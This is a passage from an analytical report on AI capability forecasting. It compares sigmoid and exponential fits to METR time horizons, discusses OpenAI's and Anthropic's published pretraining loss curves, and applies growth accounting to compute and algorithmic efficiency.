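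The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the shortfall because, by the formula above, it equals the current horizon divided by the shortfall. With a horizon of 12 hours, a shortfall of 10% puts the ceiling at 120 hours, 5% puts it at 240, and 1% puts it at 1,200. METR says it doesn't fit logistic curves to its data partly because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

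### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 models that had been at the frontier, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Three adjustable numbers set the curve's ceiling, its steepness and the date of its midpoint, where growth stops accelerating. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. On this reading, the horizon had stopped speeding up eight months before the paper appeared, and the gains since late 2024 were the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

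METR had tried a sigmoid on its earlier data and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues compared their curve with METR's exponential, and with three versions of a more complex model described below, by the average squared error in the horizon. The horizons were all under three hours at the time, so the errors only make sense in minutes:

| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
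|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The gap between errors of 27 and 340 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on measuring errors in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. A curve that put GPT-4 at 24 seconds, a tenfold miss, would add only 13 to the sum of squared errors, while one that put GPT-5 10% too low would add 188. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the five models from 2025, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit five points closely whatever the true trend.

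METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a given factor counts the same for every model. That suits the data better, since METR's measurements are uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed number of minutes. If GPT-5's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, its true value could be anywhere from 69 to 274 minutes. A curve that misses by only 5 minutes on average is fitting a good deal of measurement noise.

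Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that comparing curves fitted by different criteria is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. They write that their goal is to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Multiplying S-curves together

They also wanted a reason for expecting a plateau, beyond the shape of one curve. Their two-part model treats a language model's ability as a base ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by a boost from reasoning:

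horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the base ability and r is the quality of reasoning, which counts as zero for models without it. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Both b and r follow their own sigmoids over time. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because they think reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do, though they note that nobody has validated this assumption.

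The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In their account, base models had begun to level off and reasoning had taken over as the source of growth, but reasoning would soon level off too.

The evidence for the June 2026 date is weak. The date is more than six months after the last model in the data, and at most seven of the 15 models use reasoning. Estimating it requires estimating a ceiling from only the left side of a curve, with even fewer points than before. The table of errors also doesn't show that sigmoids describe the two parts better than exponentials. The exponential version can come very close to METR's own curve if γ₂ is near zero, so fitting it to minimize the error in minutes could have kept that error near 340. Ge and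 colleagues instead fitted it to the record of passes and failures, and its error of 2,875 is mostly due to that difference.

A theorem supports the general idea. Take k technologies, each following a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points come at regular intervals α, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and x is time. Ge and colleagues prove that f grows like e^(kx) before time 0, that its percentage growth rate then keeps falling, and that f stays between 1/4 and 1 after the last inflection point.

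The reason is easiest to see from growth rates. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A sigmoid far from its inflection point grows at a rate close to 1, at the inflection point it grows at 0.5, and well past it the rate is close to 0. The total growth rate is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet passed their inflection points. With three technologies and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the totals are:

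| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 2.98 | 2.88 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The plateau follows from fixing the number of technologies at three. If researchers added a new one every four units of time, the number that had not yet reached their inflection points would stay the same, and growth would continue at a steady rate. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a fixed number of technologies. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come.

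The theorem also fits the history of AI less well than the two-part model does. In the theorem, every technology contributes its full growth from the start, including those not yet invented, so the growth rate can only fall. In METR's data, the growth rate rises. The two-part model allows for that because reasoning adds nothing until it arrives and then adds growth of its own. The theorem therefore describes what happens after the last new technology has arrived, and we can't use it to tell whether that has happened.

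### What the next models did

METR's estimates of the pace of growth had been rising for a year. In August 2025 the LessWrong writer ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared doubling times in different periods. In January 2026 METR published new ones along with its enlarged set of tasks. With the November estimate that Faisal reports, they give:

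| Source and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt, long-run pace | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026, whole record since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Faisal, on METR's longer tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

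The figures for single years are based on only a few models, and the task set changed twice, so the exact sequence is uncertain. But none of the later estimates shows a slowdown.

The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted did not allow for this growth. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling had to be below about five hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out, but the paper did not include that model. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours once METR had made its March correction. In May it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point at which the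 old tasks became unreliable.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the paper that month in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that people tend to expect the flattening just when they are looking. For example, United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the decline leveling off, and forecasts of solar power kept showing installations leveling off while actual installations grew at the same rate year after year. His leading example is the sigmoid fitted to METR's data, because the next model after the analysis came out far above the curve. He says anyone who predicts a limit should either model what drives the growth or accept a default based on how long the trend has already lasted.

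Alexander's examples are all predictions of a limit that came too early. It would be just as easy to list forecasters who extended a trend for too long, such as Intel, which expected 10,000-megahertz processors. His examples show that the timing of a plateau is hard to guess, but not how often such guesses are wrong.

It also matters how the exponential did on the same new models. The following forecasts all start from GPT-5's horizon and release date in August 2025, except the sigmoid, which had the benefit of data up to November:

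| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025 | under 5 hours | under 5 hours |
| Doubling every 210 days | 4 hours | 11 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 6 hours | 26 hours |
| METR's measurements | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about 40 hours |

The last figure is for GPT-6 Astra and assumes a 40-hour working week. Because METR changed its tasks, the measured horizons are not strictly comparable with GPT-5's. In February the long-run exponential did no better than the sigmoid, and only the faster exponential fell inside METR's corrected interval. By November all three forecasts were too low, the sigmoid by a factor of at least eight, the long-run exponential by a factor of almost four, and the faster exponential by a factor of about one and a half. The sigmoid failed badly, but over the first six months the test results hardly distinguished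 it from METR's original trend line.

Cotra, a forecaster at METR, also missed. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The November estimate is closer to the top of her January range than to her revised guess, so she may have raised her forecast too much in response to one noisy measurement.

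*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a version of the paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts and still states that it offers no rigorous forecast itself. That caveat is a reasonable answer to the charge of having made a bad prediction. It doesn't protect the stronger claim in the abstract, that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", because capabilities grew at least exponentially across the later models.

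### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Ge and colleagues had too few models to set some aside for testing. Epoch AI found a way to do so with the same kind of data in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

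For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may bend once
- five curves that rise ever more steeply, from a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line, the horizon itself grows exponentially, so for that measure the steeper curves mean growth faster than exponential.

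The researchers compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. For time horizons, they fitted each curve to the models up to January 2024 and used it to predict later ones. Then they added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and predicted the remaining models. They repeated this until the data ran out and averaged the errors. Fitting the noise in old models' results doesn't improve the score of a curve with many adjustable numbers, because the score depends on how well it predicts new models.

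The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, a compromise between looking far ahead and having enough data. They also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on when models were released. For example, one version counted only models that set a record, and another counted only the main releases of the three largest American developers. They then removed single models or short stretches of data to see whether the winning curve changed.

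Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the pair of lines was the best curve for those three. Reasoning models started with a jump above other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Some of the steeper curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data do not determine an exact growth rate.

Individual ECI scores, which Epoch AI publishes with intervals, show both effects. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 128.9, a gain of about 3 points in 17 months. Five weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.2. The intervals for GPT-4o and o1-preview overlap slightly, so the size of this gain is uncertain, but the full o1 reached 142.3 in December. GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning released two months after o1, scored only 137.2.

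The slope is also steeper for reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained about 5.8 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while reasoning models gained about 12.7 points a year, or 2.2 times as much, from o1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Starting from o1-preview instead of o1 raises the pace to 15.9 points a year and the ratio to 2.7.

Later scores provide a rough test of those lines. If the record rose by 12.7 points for another year, it would go from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 to about 167 in November 2026. At the pace of models without reasoning, it would reach 160. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Astra was available by November at the latest, and if it came out some months earlier, its score was above the faster line. Either way, the faster pace had not ended. Astra scored 170 on mathematics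 alone and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The difference would make sense if reasoning models improved fastest on the kinds of task that developers train on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

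The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

It is also uncertain whether reasoning caused the change. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the one in time horizons to October 2024. The point where two lines meet is hard to locate, so the April date could be wrong by several months. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per question at about the time models began to write out their reasoning. Finally, nobody fitting curves in mid-2024 would have known to split the models into two kinds.

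The main limitation for the dispute over sigmoids is that none of the eight candidate curves can level off gradually towards a ceiling, although the bent line could have revealed a slowdown. Epoch AI showed that progress had sped up, but it did not test a sigmoid against the alternatives.

Anthropic's AECI, another index, also points to faster progress. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR found scores improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though METR was unsure of the cause.

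### How to test a trend for a plateau

Anyone with a list of models, release dates and scores can combine the useful parts of these studies.

1. **Fit the logarithm of the time horizon.** Measurement errors are proportional to the horizon, so this gives an old model with a horizon of minutes the same influence as a new one with a horizon of hours. The ECI needs no logarithm, because its scale comes from the odds of success, which are already in logarithmic form. A plateau in the horizon appears on this chart as a line that becomes less steep.

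2. **Hold out later models.** Sort the models by release date, fit each curve to those before a cutoff, and predict the ones after it. Choosing the held-out models at random would let the curve use information from the future. The candidates should include a straight line, a line that can bend in either direction, and a sigmoid. Few adjustable numbers are usually better. When METR left out groups of tasks to test ways of estimating horizons, a formula with one slope for all models predicted the missing results best, ahead of the standard one with a separate slope for each.

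3. **Compare the curves at six months.** Measure the misses in doublings, so that predicting 6 hours for a model that reaches 12 counts as one. With a four-month doubling time, a ceiling less than about four times the current horizon would produce a gap of at least a factor of two within six months, which is large enough to notice. A ceiling ten times higher would produce a gap of only 24%, so the comparison has to continue for at least a year. Several models in a row below the line are much stronger evidence than one.

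4. **Repeat the test on a second measure.** Time horizons and the ECI make a reasonable pair, because the ECI does not depend on estimates of human working time. Both lean towards tasks that a program can check, however, so a test that developers have not trained for, such as WeirdML, is a useful addition. If the sigmoid predicts later models better than the straight line does on one measure only, the likeliest explanation is a problem with that measure.

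## Did pretraining level off? The 2024 claim and the 2026 data

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that pretraining had stopped delivering the gains it used to. Outsiders could not check this for two years because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the necessary figures secret. Both companies have now published them.

### The claim, and what seemed to confirm it

On 9 November The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, beat GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. The report attributed the smaller gain partly to a shortage of good new text to train on. Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, believed the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg added that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen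 short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved less than its size and cost warranted. Sam Altman answered the reports with a post saying there was no wall. In December Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from.

These accounts claimed that larger pretraining runs were giving smaller gains and that text was running out. Many people went further and concluded that AI as a whole was about to stall. The Reuters article gave them little reason to, since much of it was about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, an alternative the companies had already found.

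OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model and cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. It still scored below o1 on the ECI, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it a "significant leap in intelligence". The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall" and quoted Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who said people had expected something totally new and had not got it.

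*GPT 5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* concedes Wolf's point but attributes that reception to a botched launch, the name, and the many smaller releases since GPT-4. The smaller releases are a good explanation, because people who compared GPT-5 with o3, then four months old, saw only a modest step, even though the step from GPT-4 was very large.

### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, to support a proposal that companies pace their development by this measure. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, and that a compressor and a predictor are the same thing. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it takes to store the text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5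 would need about 1.43 bits per token of the test text and GPT-6.2 Astra about 1.10.

The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives rounded values for the two oldest models. The rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three very strong internal models"), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

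| OpenAI model | Release | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

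From GPT-4 to o3, a period of 25 months, the loss fell by less than 0.01. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as almost flat for even longer, up to GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. GPT-5's loss was about the same as GPT-4's, so the model gave the public almost no evidence about whether larger pretraining runs still worked.

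Two days after OpenAI published, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line that could bend once. The line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, so the bend does not depend on it.

The figure of 7.1 is less certain than the bend. The early slope of 0.022 a year averages a sharp fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long stretch of almost no change, and it is not close to the rate in either period. Other reasonable fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to METR as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The 13 models also probably don't come from 13 separate pretraining runs. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have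 such similar losses that OpenAI may well have built all three on the same pretrained model, in which case their losses stayed flat because OpenAI used one pretraining run for a year.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud arrived very close to the bend in METR's chart. The five or six months between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would also leave time for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw does not insist that this explanation is right, but treats it as the default hypothesis and criticizes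 METR for leaving it out.

Others credit AI systems that now help with the research, which would make the faster pace more likely to last. The two explanations imply different results for 2027. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog of ideas, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 pace, or about a year and a half at the earlier one. It is much harder to predict whether those abilities will appear at that level. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

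Part of the shape could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects so, while thezvi doubts it but does not rule it out. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 per token would equal 0.859 in GPT-4's units. The true improvement on GPT-4 would then be about 0.05, almost none of which appears in the published figures. An uncorrected tokenizer change could make 2023 and 2024 look flatter than they were, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

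OpenAI also concedes that it has little held-out text, but every model was scored on the same text, so much of the luck cancels when two models are compared. A more serious limitation is that the text is all code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix as a source of future gains. A company that raised that share would lower its loss on code without necessarily predicting other text any better. OpenAI's codebase may also be easier for the newest models to predict because AI models wrote some of it.

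Three further sets of figures would help separate these explanations. Losses on several kinds of text, all split with the same tokenizer, would test for artifacts. The end date of each pretraining run would show which releases shared a run. The third, which Raschka asks for, is a chart of loss against training compute. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the curve bent because the company used more compute or because it used it more efficiently.

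### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. These are some of them, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
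| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 does not mean its model is three times better than OpenAI's at 0.732, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. For example, dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would make a figure on code roughly three times smaller without any change in the model. The slopes are also in different units, so the only fair comparison is how each curve's rate of improvement changed over time.

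METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from there to the November internal model. Counting only released models, as METR did for OpenAI, removes most of that speed-up. METR says part of the contrast between the companies comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's curve was nearly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

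Percentages remove the difference in units but not the difference in text. OpenAI cut its loss by 19% between GPT-4o and its internal model. Anthropic also cut its loss by 19% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after GPT-4o, and its own internal model. The match is probably partly luck. But Anthropic had made about half of its cut by April 2026, while OpenAI had made almost none by GPT-5.2, around the end of 2025. That pattern fits gw's account of a company catching up. If AI assistance were the main cause, one would expect a similar bend at Anthropic, whose staff also rely heavily on AI. Anthropic's bend is smaller, though some shared cause is still possible.

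### Gains that the loss does not register

Some very large gains did not show up in the loss. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores 10.5 points higher. The loss can even rank two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

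Progress was therefore fast in the years when OpenAI's loss was flat. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models alone account for the ECI's acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale RL, about a year apart.

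In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began falling several times faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. On the AECI, OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed flat, and about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.14.

METR offers a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for instance by working through a problem in many steps. To use invented numbers, if better prediction added 2 index points in 2025 and 10 in 2026, while better use of long outputs added 14 and then 6, the index would rise by 16 points in both years and show no bend.

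If that is what happened, gains from the later stages of training slowed at OpenAI in 2026 and faster pretraining made up for the slowdown, the reverse of 2024. The data do not establish this, because OpenAI may not have had time to do as much RL on its newest pretrained models as on the old ones, and a given fall in loss may not produce the same gain in index points at every level. But anyone looking for a plateau now should check RL as carefully as people checked pretraining two years ago.

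### What the 2024 claim got right and wrong

The reports were right that pretraining gains had shrunk at OpenAI. Its loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed for nearly three years. In the published data, Anthropic's flat stretch lasted only eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, though it included the month when the reports appeared.

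Sutskever's word "plateaued" was too strong. Scaling laws predict smaller gains from bigger models even when nothing has gone wrong. In their usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed proportion of the error that a better model could still avoid. If that avoidable error is 0.30 and each step removes a quarter of it, the first step gains 0.075 and the second 0.056. GPT-4.5 also predicted the test code clearly better than GPT-4o, by 0.028, so a larger run still helped. Customers judged the improvement too small for the price, but that doesn't mean the gains had stopped. Later models reached a much lower loss than GPT-4.5, so any flattening in OpenAI's curve did not come from nearing the minimum loss that even an ideal model would have.

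OpenAI's pretraining is the closest the period comes to a true plateau, because the company seems to have kept trying to improve it and failing. Clayton Christensen tested such cases in disk drives by looking for a firm that got further with the same technology. Anthropic was such a firm, since its pretraining loss fell by a tenth between February 2025 and April 2026. So the obstacle was probably OpenAI's execution more than a limit of the method.

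The claim that data was running out has held up less well as an explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025, then gave them ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. So developers could improve a model by choosing and cleaning its text, without finding much more of it. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train on only about ten billion tokens. A run that small can use just the best text, while a leading model has to train on trillions of tokens. The experiment shows that text quality matters a great deal, but it can't show that there is enough good text to train a leading model.

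In November 2024, outside observers had no loss figures, only accounts from unnamed employees about models the public could not test. But o1-preview had been publicly available for two months and showed large gains in mathematics and code. The sensible conclusion was that bigger pretraining runs were disappointing some companies and that AI progress as a whole showed no sign yet of slowing.

Better data would not have been enough to predict the drop in loss that followed. At the end of 2025, someone at OpenAI with all the company's loss figures could have drawn a nearly level line through almost three years of releases and expected the next model to have a loss of about 0.90. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. The best hint that loss would fall further was GPT-4.5, the one model well below the line, but most people had taken it as proof of the plateau.

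## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

Companies improve their models mostly by using more compute and by finding better methods. If either input is about to run short, performance could slow even though the curves show no sign of it yet. Growth accounting puts both inputs on one scale. Economists use it to split a country's growth between workers, machines and technology, and for AI the formula is

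effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 6-fold, effective compute grows 24-fold. If compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold a year while efficiency keeps its pace, effective compute grows only 9-fold. Capability scores such as the ECI rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so their annual growth would slow by about 31%, in proportion to the drop from ln 24 (3.18) to ln 9 (2.20). A gain that used to take a year would take about 17 months.

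### When better algorithms need compute too

The 31% figure is based on the assumption that algorithms improve at the same pace however many chips researchers have. But researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it works, which takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from ryan_greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, halving research compute while keeping the same staff would slow software progress by 27%.

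Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the dependence stronger. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, much as chip companies needed ever more researchers. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If compute growth halves, efficiency growth halves too, and so does the growth of the time horizon.

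They also tried a version in which staff matter as well as experiments, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. This table applies each assumption to the example above, in which compute growth falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold:

| Better algorithms depend on | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
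| Neither compute nor staff | 6-fold | 9-fold | 31% |
| Compute and staff | 2.8-fold | 4.2-fold | 54% |
| Compute alone | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 71% |

The drop would not come all at once, but in their model most of it arrives within a year or two.

Some methods also help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson expects this to have little effect on measured progress, because companies probably measure it every few months and their runs do not grow much in that time. Over several years of flat compute, though, the missed gains could add up. Patel and Han similarly suspect that better model designs mattered less for saving compute than for making huge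 runs workable, for example by keeping them stable across very large clusters of chips.

### How long a slowdown would delay capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the horizon responds steadily to compute, using two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share training methods and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizons rose along nearly parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. The trend flattened a little at the highest levels of compute, and the data cover only two model families, so the researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

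They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, even AI that can do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

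These dates are outdated. The forecast assumed that the horizon doubled every seven months, but METR's November 2026 estimate is about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about a week. The model also assumes a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, but the horizon's exponential growth rate has nearly doubled with no sign of a similar jump in compute growth. The model's proportions may still be useful. If it is right about how progress depends on compute, halving compute growth today would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 7.

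### How fast efficiency is growing

The 6-fold figure in the example is the estimate Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. They combined their capability scale with data on how much compute developers had used, and separated the gains that came with more compute from those that came with later methods. As a simplified illustration, suppose ten times the compute adds 0.4 units of capability, and using methods from a year later with the same compute adds 0.31. A year of better methods is then worth 10^(0.31/0.4) times as much compute, or about 6 times. If compute also grew 4-fold a year, capability would rise by about 0.55 units a year, which is the pace they measured at the frontier.

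Other estimates differ widely. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5-fold a year from time horizons, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post republished by MIRI, estimates about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The 20-fold figure is for *catch-up* progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its outputs, so they can save more compute than the leader can. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that even estimates that agree closely can measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running one.

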